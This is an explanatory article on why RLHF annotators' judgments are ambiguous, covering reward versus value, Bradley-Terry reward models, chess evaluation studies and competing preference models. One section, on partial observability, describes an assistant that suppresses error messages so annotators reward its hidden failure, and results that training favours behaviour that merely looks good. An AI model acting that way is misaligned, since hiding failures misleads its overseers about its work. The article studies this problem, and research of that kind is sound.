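# Ambiguous value judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and how to reduce them

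## What annotators are asked, and what makes the question ambiguous

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an artificial agent on people's judgments of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula that scores everything the agent does, and for many tasks nobody can write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In RLHF, people answer a question about the agent's behaviour, usually which of two pieces of behaviour is better. A separate model learns from their answers to produce the missing scores, and the agent trains on those scores. Annotators are the people who give these judgments; researchers also call them labelers, raters or contractors.

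Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on annotators' answers meaning what the algorithm's designers take them to mean, but the question often leaves that open. "Which of these is better?" can mean better so far or better placed for what comes next, so two attentive people can give opposite answers without either being mistaken. This ambiguity comes from the difference between reward and value.

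### Reward and value

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a small driving game that helps explain the terms. A vehicle moves over a grid. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one point, and reaching the goal marker adds 50 points and ends the game.

The agent is whatever steers the vehicle. A state is the vehicle's position and the set of coins remaining at one moment. An action is a move to a neighbouring square, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how good one step is in itself. It is −1 for moving onto an empty square, 0 for moving onto a coin (−1 for the move, +1 for the coin), and 49 for moving onto the goal. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment until the end of the game.

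Now put the vehicle three moves from the goal. If it drives straight there, the return is −1 − 1 + 49 = 47. If it dawdles and takes ten moves, the return is 40. If it circles for ever, it loses a point per move without end. The square is the same each time, so it makes no sense to ask what the square is worth until somebody fixes the policy that the agent will follow from there. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is

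$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The formula adds up the rewards *r* of all the steps that follow when the agent starts in *s* and π chooses every action. The 𝔼 means that this sum is averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the driving game doesn't use one.

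The move with the higher reward can lead to the state with the lower value. Suppose a coin lies directly behind the vehicle, four moves from the goal. Reversing onto it has a reward of 0 and driving forward has a reward of −1, so reversing is better on immediate reward alone. But reversing leaves the vehicle four moves from the goal, in a state worth 46, while driving forward leaves it two moves away, in a state worth 48. Adding each move's reward to the value of the resulting state gives 46 for reversing and 47 for driving forward.

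Sutton and Barto, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, call values much harder to determine than rewards. The environment provides rewards directly, whereas an agent has to estimate values repeatedly from long experience. Chess is an extreme case because its natural rewards, according to a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including every position before the end. Rewards therefore don't help a person judge a middlegame position. The person has to estimate its value by forecasting how somebody will play the rest of the game, but is seldom told whose play to assume.

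### From clips to a reward model

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and comparisons before 2017. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots, and later work still builds on their procedure. The agent never sees the true score (in the Atari games they blanked it out on the screen). Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
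2. Software cuts segments, short stretches of behaviour, out of the recordings and shows an annotator two of them as clips of one to two seconds. The annotator picks one, or marks a tie, or marks that she can't tell.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from all the answers so far to predict a reward for every step. The agent trains on these predictions.

To decide which pairs to show, they trained several reward models and chose the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method crude and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

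There is a gap to bridge here, because the annotator compares whole clips and the reward model has to score single steps. Christiano and colleagues bridged it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards in each clip. The probability that the annotator prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is then

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

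where *o* is what the agent observes at each step, *a* is what it does, and *r̂* is the predicted reward. Only the difference between the two sums matters. Equal sums give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, a lead of three points 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess turn a rating difference into a chance of winning in a similar way.

Training adjusts *r̂* until the formula assigns high probability to the answers that annotators really gave. In technical terms it minimises the cross-entropy loss

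$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]$$

where μ records the answer: all of its weight on the chosen clip, or half on each for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" never enter the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that an annotator answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people slip at a steady rate even when the right answer is obvious. This keeps the predicted probability from ever rising above 95 per cent.

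The method needed surprisingly little feedback. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, and 700 answers brought the simulated robots close to their performance with the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 answers, were more mixed. A backflip had no ready-made reward formula, but 900 answers given in under an hour were enough to teach it. However, Christiano and colleagues gave the backflip answers themselves, so nobody had to interpret a question someone else had written.

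The sum in the formula, called the partial return, covers only the steps inside the clip. If one clip shows the vehicle reversing onto the coin and another shows it driving forward, the formula fits an annotator who prefers the coin clip. An annotator who prefers the forward clip is judging value, and the reward model can fit her answer only by treating the forward move as rewarding in itself. This can sometimes help. In the racing game Enduro, annotators tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even before the agent had passed one, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the true score. The annotators' answers seem to have partly reflected value, and this seems to have helped the agent learn faster. Nobody planned this effect, and it may not occur in other tasks.

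The scheme is still standard in 2026. *RENEW* (2026) describes comparisons of segments with the Bradley-Terry formula as the typical form of RLHF, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) applies it to language models, where the model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a whole response is one action. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which annotators compare two responses and training then pushes the language model towards high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most such training treats a response as a single step, which makes the different readings of "better" that cause problems in longer tasks largely equivalent.

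### The four parts of a feedback specification

A feedback specification is everything that fixes what an answer means. It has four parts, and the instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors contain all of them:

- The question. Contractors had to "select the one in which better things happen".
- The criterion, which settles what "better" means in the task. For a simulated robot called Hopper it was movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.
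- The evidence that counts. Contractors were to judge only what they witnessed in the clip, and in the Atari games to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached.
- The permitted answers: left, right, "tie" and "can't tell".

Any of these can be ambiguous, starting with the question. Suppose annotators are asked only "Which clip is better?", without the careful wording the contractors were given. An annotator who counts points picks the vehicle that reverses onto the coin, while one who considers which vehicle made the better decision picks the one on the road. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define several such readings mathematically and show pairs of clips that the readings rank in opposite orders. They also cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. The 2017 Atari instructions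 began by telling contractors that they would be teaching an AI, and a contractor who takes the teaching seriously might well favour a clumsy attempt at the right thing over a lucky result.

The criterion for BeamRider, a shooting game, was that hitting enemy ships is good and getting hit is very bad. It didn't specify how many enemy ships make up for one hit, so contractors could use quite different numbers and all obey the instructions. Hopper's ranked criteria avoid this problem, but height only matters when two robots are "roughly tied" on movement, and contractors had to decide for themselves what counted as a rough tie.

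Ambiguity about evidence tends to arise at the start or end of a clip. If a clip ends with the vehicle one square from the goal, the annotator must decide whether to count the 50 points that any sensible driver would collect on the next move. Christiano and colleagues' rule about witnessed events excludes them. They still needed another rule for clips that begin with the agent already dead. Contractors were to treat these as average play, unless the clip might contain a single frame of the death, in which case it was definitely bad.

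Annotators' answers are ambiguous when one button serves several purposes. If "tie" is the only alternative to choosing a clip, one annotator will press it because both clips are equally good and another because the vehicle left the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that designers often offer one option for incomparable, uncertain or similar cases and then treat every use of it as equal preference. The reward model is then trained to rate a clip nobody could judge as equal to the clip it was paired with. A separate "can't tell" button distinguishes these cases from ties.

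### Ambiguity and its lookalikes

A feedback specification is ambiguous if careful annotators can all follow it and still give different answers. One annotator can also give different answers on different days by interpreting the specification differently. Conflicting answers can have several other causes that call for different remedies, and the answers alone don't show whether ambiguity is the cause.

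Carelessness is the easiest problem to distinguish from ambiguity. A tired contractor who presses the wrong arrow key will take her answer back if she sees the pair again, and rewriting the question would not prevent her mistake. The annotator who chose the coin because she was counting points would stand by her choice, and could quote the question to justify it.

An annotator may also understand the question but have no opinion. If two vehicles each cross three empty squares, for example, she may not care which is better, and if she has to choose, she will pick at random. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite psychological research by Lichtenstein and Slovic, according to which people often construct their preferences while answering, so that the preferences shift over time or with how the question is asked. A person can therefore contradict herself a week later even about a question that has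 only one reading, which means that not every such reversal is due to ambiguity.

Annotators can also disagree about values. Another version of the driving game includes a sheep. With the points removed, annotators might compare a fast route that passes close to the sheep with a slow one that keeps well clear. Two annotators may agree that the question is about weighing speed against the risk to the sheep and still choose differently. Better wording won't resolve this disagreement, and it shouldn't, because a new question that makes them agree is probably about something else.

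A rough way to check whether ambiguity caused a disagreement is to write out the competing readings and have each annotator answer under each one. If the conflict disappears, ambiguity was the cause. If careful people still differ under the same reading, the cause is more likely to be their values or the lack of a settled opinion. The check works less well when the criterion is itself a value word, because two people who disagree about whether a response is harmless may disagree about what the word means or about harm itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Buyl and colleagues, which found that annotators applying principles such as "helpful" and "harmless" had a great deal of discretion and used it differently.

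For the same reason, agreement figures need careful reading. Kaufmann and colleagues report that in an early language-model project by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers choosing among four options agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. They agreed with their paid annotators only 38 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The gap suggests that the researchers shared an understanding of the task that their instructions didn't convey, though less careful annotators would also have produced a gap. Stiennon and colleagues later gave annotators detailed instructions, regular feedback and an open line to the researchers, and the two groups agreed 77 per cent of the time. That was a different project, so the higher figure can't be credited entirely to the instructions. Even the researchers there, who knew best what the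 question meant, agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time.

### Before the answer or after it

Methods that change what annotators are asked, told, taught or shown before they answer reduce ambiguity. Other methods work around it by changing how the algorithm filters, models or replaces the answers afterwards, which leaves the question as unclear as it was.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce ambiguity by rewording the question to ask for one particular quantity. They say they want to change how people turn what they care about into a choice between two clips, without changing what people care about.

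One way to work around the ambiguity is the reliability coefficient β, one of several noise models that Kaufmann and colleagues describe. The algorithm multiplies the difference between the clips' summed rewards by each annotator's β, which is higher for more reliable annotators. If one clip leads by one point, an annotator has a 73 per cent chance of preferring it at β = 1 but only 55 per cent at β = 0.2, and answers from annotators with a low β affect the reward model less. This makes sense for people who press the wrong key. But if most annotators pick the coin, someone who steadily picks the road will also end up with a low β, and the algorithm will discount their answers even though they are consistent with a different reading of the question.

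Some designs both clarify the question and filter the answers. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a "can't tell" button, which made the meaning of a tie clearer before anyone answered. They then dropped every pair marked that way, which filtered the answers but did not remove whatever had made those clips hard to judge.

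## Why people give inconsistent values to states in complex games

Annotators can disagree about the value of a position in chess or Go for several reasons. Asking them a better question would remove some of these, but others come from the difficulty of the game or from the way people naturally give feedback.

### The value depends on who plays on

Suppose that in a chess position White can sacrifice a rook and win if it finds the right five moves afterwards. Say a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, ignoring draws. An expert playing White would win 95 per cent of the time, so the value under expert play is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The agent in training usually goes wrong after the sacrifice and wins only 30 per cent of the time, so the value under its present policy is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40. If one annotator answers 0.90 and another −0.40, both are correct, because the first value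 assumes expert play and the second assumes the agent's.

The same problem arises when annotators compare positions instead of giving each one a number. Suppose a second, quieter position gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning whether the expert or the agent continues the game, so its value is 0.20 either way. An annotator who assumes expert play prefers the position with the sacrifice, while one who assumes the current agent will play prefers the quiet one.

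Learning algorithms differ in which policy they assume annotators have in mind when judging a decision. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes human feedback as a rating of the agent's decision against some forecast of its future behaviour. The TAMER algorithm assumes that this forecast is based on a fixed, ideal policy, while the later COACH algorithm assumes that it is based on the agent's current policy. Either algorithm will misinterpret feedback from an annotator who had the other policy in mind.

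Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, also assume a particular kind of play. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* used Stockfish 17, which looked 22 moves ahead, assuming that both sides always find the best reply. Stockfish's estimated rating is above 3,600, while the highest-rated human was rated 2,839 in August 2025. Its value for a position therefore forecasts the result of much stronger play than any two people could produce.

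Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, tested how well such forecasts fit human games. He took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality and that players on the website Lichess had reached about 16 million times in one month. After adjusting for the players' ratings, he found that human results typically favoured one side by about two percentage points, White in some positions and Black in others. To check whether this was chance, he divided the players into two groups with no accounts in common and measured each position's advantage separately in each group. The advantage in one group predicted the advantage in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean that it carried over in full and 0 would mean no linear relation. The study is a preprint, and players choose their openings, so some of the advantage may come from players who know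 a line unusually well. The effect is small, but it appears even in positions where the engine's evaluation of equality is most reliable.

The gap grows when the players differ in strength. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed more than 700,000 positions from tournament games. A rating advantage of 150 points made up for a disadvantage of more than a pawn, as measured by the Stockfish version they used. They also found that people scored 2 to 3 per cent less from a position of a given value when it was their turn to move than when it was their opponent's. Their explanation is that the player to move has the first chance to blunder. The difference disappeared in games between computers, which seldom blunder so badly.

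Players with equal ratings can also perform differently. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) compared an engine set to a rating of 1500 with people rated 1500 to 1520, starting from positions with the same expected score. It treats the engine's results as an upper bound for people and lowers one average score from 0.71 to 0.63 as a cautious estimate for people. So even an instruction to "assume average club players" leaves an annotator some room for interpretation.

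### The consequences lie too deep to calculate

Specifying the policy would give the question one correct answer, but the annotator would still have to work it out. The Chessprogramming wiki points out that someone who could calculate every line of play to the end would need only three values: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. A value in between is either a prediction about fallible players or a reflection of the judge's own uncertainty.

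Nobody can calculate every line from a middlegame chess position to the end of the game. If each side has 40 legal moves at every turn, the next two moves by each side can be played in 40⁴ ways, or about 2.6 million. People examine a handful of these lines and judge by feel where they lead. Two annotators may give the same position different values because one considered a knight move and the other a pawn push. An annotator who sees the position again may also change her own value because she notices a threat she missed the first time.

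An annotator who misjudges a square in the driving game soon finds out from the points scored. In chess, she gets no such feedback until the game ends, and even then she can't tell from the result which of forty earlier positions she misjudged. This is one reason designers often have an algorithm estimate the values by learning from finished games.

*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a position's complexity affects how accurately players judge it. The researchers showed 63 strong players 56 positions from professional games, each for five seconds. The players rated each position on a seven-point scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of the engine Fritz 12. The players' ratings differed from the engine's by an average of 1.31 points in simple positions, which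 had about 16 pieces on the board, and 1.50 points in complex ones, which had about 25.

Like a tired contractor's slips, calculation errors aren't ambiguity. More time or better evidence may prevent them, but a clearer question won't.

### Material, safety and progress have no stated exchange rate

Since players can't calculate to the end of the game, they judge a position by its visible features. Chess manuals list criteria for comparing the two sides: king safety, material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, pawn structure, space, control of the centre and initiative. According to Chassy and colleagues, the manuals typically don't explain how to combine these criteria, for example whether extra space makes up for a weak king.

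Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has an exposed king. Two annotators who both follow the manual can still disagree about which side is better. One who thinks the exposed king is a disadvantage worth half a pawn will rate White half a pawn ahead, while one who thinks it is worth two pawns will rate White a pawn behind.

In principle, chess has a correct exchange rate between material and safety, because both matter only through their effect on the result. But that rate changes with the position and the players. For example, an exposed king is a bigger disadvantage against an opponent who knows how to attack it. Many tasks outside board games have no result that could determine the rate. If a cleaning robot works faster but breaks more plates, the exchange rate between speed and breakage has to come from the instructions or, as in BeamRider, from each annotator.

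Even professional chess writing has no settled way to record such trade-offs. Besides the seven standard verdicts, commentators use one symbol for an unclear position and another for a player who has positional compensation for lost material, a judgment that requires weighing material against everything else. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, which used commentators' verdicts to tune a chess program, left out positions marked with either symbol because chess literature doesn't use the symbols consistently.

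### Scores have no fixed zero or unit

An annotator who knows which of two clips she prefers may still score them inconsistently. Suppose she gives them 6 and 8 out of ten on Monday, then 4 and 6 on Friday, after several days of watching better play. She still prefers the second clip by two points. But if the designers pool the scores from both days, Monday's 6 for the worse clip equals Friday's 6 for the better one, and a reward model that compares those scores will learn that the clips are equally good.

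Here the zero of her scale moved by two points. The unit can also change, for instance if she starts using the whole scale and gives the clips 2 and 9. In symbols, her score for a clip is

$$\text{score}=a+b\,v$$

where *v* is her opinion of the clip, *a* is the zero of her scale that day and *b*, a positive number, is its unit. When she compares two clips, *a* and *b* are the same for both, so the clip with the higher *v* wins whatever they are.

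Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that algorithms should account for this sort of drift, because people's knowledge, fatigue and motivation change while they give feedback. Their position paper has no data on how large the drift is.

Chess engines have a similar problem with units. They report values in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but Regan and colleagues found that Stockfish's values were about 1.5 times as large as most other programs'. The meaning of a centipawn also varies within one program. *Computers and chess masters* points out that losing 200 centipawns is a serious blunder in a balanced position but hardly matters in a decided one. On the curve that Regan and colleagues fitted to human games, falling from 0 to −200 centipawns lowers a player's expected score from 48 to 17 per cent of the available points, while falling from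 +1,000 to +800 lowers it from 98.3 to 98.2 per cent. Annotators who think in pawns will therefore space their scores quite differently from annotators who think in winning chances, even if they all rank every position in the same order.

Comparisons avoid the drift, but a single answer doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was. The reward model therefore has to infer the size of the gap from how often people choose one clip over the other. No number of comparisons can determine the zero point of the scale, but this does no harm, because adding the same constant to the return of every possible game leaves the best policy unchanged.

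Christiano and colleagues said they asked people for comparisons rather than scores mainly because consistent comparisons were much easier to get, especially in the simulated robot tasks and in tasks such as the backflip. They reported this from experience and gave no figures.

A 2017 experiment tested comparisons against scores, but without human judges. A program that knew the true reward either chose the better of two clips or reported each clip's total reward, and the reward model learned from one kind of answer or the other. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks. The researchers thought this was because reward sizes varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, they had already reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, and neither method won consistently. The experiment therefore supports comparisons where reward sizes vary widely, but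 it did not measure how consistently people score. Its networks were also very small by today's standards, so the margin may not carry over to current reward models.

### The clip hides part of the situation

In the Atari game Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. Christiano and colleagues trained one agent on comparisons made by a program and another on comparisons made by people. The first eventually came close to an agent trained on the true score, but the second never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge, which is plausible, but they trained the human-feedback agent only once. They also mentioned problems that could have affected any of the games, including labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors and contractors' uneven pace of work.

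When a clip hides something, the annotator fills the gap with a guess. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this guess into the formula for her choice. She sees observations *o* but not the full sequence of states *s*, and she holds a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about which states lie behind what she sees. She then compares the returns that she expects under this belief:

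$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B(\cdot\mid o)}[G(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B(\cdot\mid o')}[G(s)]\right)\right)$$

*G* is the true return, and β is the annotator's reliability. The function σ turns the difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the clip shows everything, the annotator is certain and the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry one.

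The main example is a software assistant that installs a graphics driver successfully and then fails to install a second program. If the error message appears in the log, the annotator counts +1 for the driver and −5 for the error, a total of −4. If the assistant suppresses error messages, the log shows only the driver installation. An annotator who assumes that nothing failed gives this log +1 and prefers it to the one with the error, so training rewards the assistant for hiding its failure.

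A more suspicious annotator would value the same log differently. Suppose a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, she values the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5. At 50 per cent, she values it at −1.5. Two annotators can thus agree completely about what counts as good and still disagree about the log, because the log doesn't show for certain what happened.

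Lang and colleagues also showed that standard training on such feedback favours behaviour that looks good to the annotator, whatever its true return. They proved that when each state always produces the same observation, an agent that is optimal by this standard but not by true return must either make annotators overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would, or give up some true return to make a better impression, or both. It might make a better impression by cluttering its output with needless detail, for example. In small experiments, an algorithm that took the annotator's beliefs into account did better. However, this approach requires knowing those beliefs, and in some situations several very different return functions fit the feedback even when the beliefs are known perfectly.

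The missing context and the unnamed policy are closely related. Lang and colleagues note that an annotator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works could calculate the expected return and judge correctly without seeing anything. Real annotators know neither, so missing context affects their judgments.

### People grade improvement

In all the causes so far, the annotator is trying to report how good something is, but people who think of themselves as teachers may be doing something else. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told the workers beforehand how well the dog already performed. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a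 needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

Each worker saw the dog complete the task three times and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The slider's labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. The dog behaved according to its description in the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the long route, so all the workers rated the same first step:

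| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers praised a step if they had seen a bad dog and punished the same step if they had seen an alright or good one.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

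*Q* is the return expected if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π, and *V* is the ordinary value of the state under π. The advantage measures how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the long route 5 and the best route 8. The long route has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3 for a dog that always crosses the green, but 5 − 8 = −3 for a dog that has mastered the best route, because the same 5 points are compared with a different usual performance.

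The advantage doesn't explain all of the results. A dog that repeats its usual long route has an advantage of zero, yet the workers punished it. On average, they punished it more severely than the good dog that had got worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They may have been comparing the dog's route with the best one as well as with its past routes. The slider may have encouraged this, since workers used it to reward or punish the dog rather than to rate how good the step was. Asking about the value of a state might produce a weaker effect.

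If an annotator grades improvement, her scores can drift over a long project even if she never gets tired or changes her mind. As the agent learns, its usual performance rises, and behaviour that earned praise in the first week earns nothing in the third. An algorithm that assumes a fixed standard will lower its estimate of that behaviour's value. MacGlashan and colleagues report that this can make an agent trained with TAMER unlearn what it learned. They designed COACH to treat feedback as an advantage. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also settle on inferior behaviour, even when the feedback really is an advantage. They proposed a modified version and proved that it converges.

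To grade improvement, an annotator also has to notice it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from human feedback more than how people can tell whether their feedback improved a policy. Annotators with different impressions of the agent's progress will grade against different baselines.

### How far expertise helps

One could object that this describes only amateurs. Strong chess players evaluate positions all the time and test their judgment in games, so perhaps the designers only need to hire experts.

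The study by Chassy and colleagues gives this objection some support. Candidate masters, the weakest group, differed from the engine's evaluation by 1.58 steps on average, masters by 1.52, international players by 1.39 and world-class players by 1.17. Rating accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in players' errors, a strong relationship for judgments made after five seconds. The better players didn't take longer to answer.

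Even strong players made large errors in absolute terms. The positions were spread evenly over the seven verdicts, so somebody who answered "equal" every time would have missed by 12/7, or 1.71 steps on average. Candidate masters, who are far stronger than most club players, did only slightly better. World-class players were still more than one step out, enough to turn a small advantage into a clear one. The players had only five seconds per position and would surely have done better with several minutes. But Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent about as long on each answer, so a large labelling project could plausibly use similar conditions.

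The study measured accuracy, not consistency. Someone who always answers "equal" is perfectly consistent, even when the answer is wrong. Some of the players' errors may also have been differences of interpretation. The engine's verdict assumes strong play by both sides, so a player who judged by practical chances would be marked wrong whenever that led to a different verdict. A player could also agree with the engine about a position but draw the line between a "small" and a "clear" advantage in a different place. Each player took part in a single session, so the results can't show whether a player would give the same verdict a week later.

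Expertise helps most with looking ahead and with weighing one criterion against another. Chassy and colleagues report that strong players rarely go through the manual's criteria one by one. They recognise familiar patterns and form an overall impression, so they don't have to decide explicitly how much king safety is worth. Even so, the experts made larger errors in complex positions. The players' errors fell so slowly as ratings rose that the fitted line reaches zero only at a rating of 4,366, about 1,500 points above the world's best player at the time.

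Experts also get some help with scores from a shared vocabulary, since every strong player knows the seven verdicts, but they have less practice with probabilities. *Calibration in chess*, a blog post, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who guessed that very good players can reliably tell a certainly lost game from a probably lost one but knew of no evidence for this. Experts are also good at guessing what happened just before a clip began, but they can't recover an error message missing from the log.

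An annotator who knows more about chess still doesn't know whose play to assume. Expertise may even widen the gap between annotators, because an expert who sees the winning sacrifice will naturally imagine a player who can carry it out and answer 0.90, although the agent will probably lose. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) suggests that experts would often make this mistake when the player is weak. It measured how hard engine-approved lines are to follow, and for beginners and intermediate players they remained hard across a broad range of evaluations. To forecast the current agent's results, an expert has to know the agent's weaknesses as well as the game.

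People with teaching experience could be more inclined to grade improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues consider it a useful training strategy to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it later, and they want agents to benefit from the methods of expert animal trainers. An experienced trainer may therefore change her standard on purpose, which is a mistake only if the designers wanted a fixed standard.

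## Choosing the quantity the question asks about

Designers who want a fixed standard have to choose the quantity that a perfect answer would depend on before they write the question. They also have to build that quantity into the preference model, the formula the algorithm uses to predict an annotator's answers from a reward function. If the question and the formula don't match, the algorithm will misinterpret annotators' answers even if they follow the question perfectly.

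The question "Which clip is better?" leaves each annotator to decide what "better" means. It could mean that the clip collected more reward, contained better decisions, or improved the agent's prospects more. Each of these meanings has an exact formula.

### Three formulas for "better"

Take a clip σ of *n* steps. The agent starts in state *s*₀, takes action *a*₀, receives reward *r*₀ and moves to state *s*₁, and so on until it reaches *s*ₙ. The partial return is the reward it collects on the way:

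$$\text{partial return}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

The regret adds up how much each decision gave up:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\left[V^{*}(s_t)-Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

As before, *V* is the value of a state and *Q* is the return expected after a particular action. The star means that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Regret is zero for a best action and positive for any other, so lower is better. It is the advantage from the virtual-dog experiment with the sign reversed, except that it compares each action with the best one available instead of with the agent's usual behaviour.

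The change in expected return compares the agent's prospects before and after the clip:

$$\Delta(\sigma)=\left(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^{*}(s_n)\right)-V^{*}(s_0)$$

The last two formulas settle who plays on by assuming best play.

Two hypothetical clips from the driving game show how the readings conflict. In both, the vehicle starts four moves from the goal. Each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. In clip A, the vehicle drives three squares away from the goal and picks up two coins. In clip B, it drives three squares towards the goal and finds no coins.

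| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Value of the start state | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Value of the end state | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Change in expected return | (−1 + 43) − 46 = −4 | (−3 + 49) − 46 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Clip A is better by partial return, and clip B is better by the other two quantities. The detour takes three moves out and three moves back, which loses six points, and the coins add back only two.

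The Bradley-Terry formula can predict the annotator's choice under a given reading if the clips' scores under that reading replace their summed rewards. For regret, the score is the regret with a minus sign. Under partial return, A scores 2 points higher than B, so the formula predicts an 88 per cent chance that the annotator chooses A. Under regret, B scores 4 points higher and has a 98 per cent chance of being chosen. These percentages depend on how strongly a one-point difference affects annotators' choices, so researchers usually fit a scale factor to the data before comparing preference models.

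Regret and change in expected return agree in this example because the driving game involves no chance. When an action has only one possible result, *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) equals the reward *r*ₜ plus the value of the next state. The values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel in the sum, so regret equals the negative of the change in expected return.

### Good outcomes and good decisions

A bad decision can have a good outcome by chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a 0.5 per cent chance of winning 100. Buying one is a bad decision because the expected result is 0.005 × 100 − 1 = −0.5 points, while not buying one is worth 0.

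| What the clip shows | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps its money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It buys a ticket and loses | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| It buys a ticket, wins and collects the prize | 99 | 99 | 0.5 |
| It buys a ticket and wins, but the clip ends before it collects the prize | −1 | 99 | 0.5 |

In the last row, all three readings differ. An annotator who counts only what the agent received sees a lost point. One who considers the agent's prospects sees a large reward still to come. One who judges the decision sees the same mistake as in the losing clip, because the draw came after the agent had made its choice.

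A learner can still make good decisions from judgments of outcomes. If it infers that winning is worth 99 points and losing −1, and it knows the odds, it can calculate that tickets are a bad buy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answers, since answers about partial return show that winning beats losing and answers about regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. Designers would have to keep the two sets apart and fit each with its own formula, because pooling them would recreate the original ambiguity.

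### Which reading people follow

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a preference model and tested it against partial return. The test used a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. This was an earlier version of the driving game, with the same points for moves, coins and the destination, except that each move on brick road lost 2 points instead of 1. Roadblocks took away 1 point, and hitting a sheep lost 50 points and ended the game.

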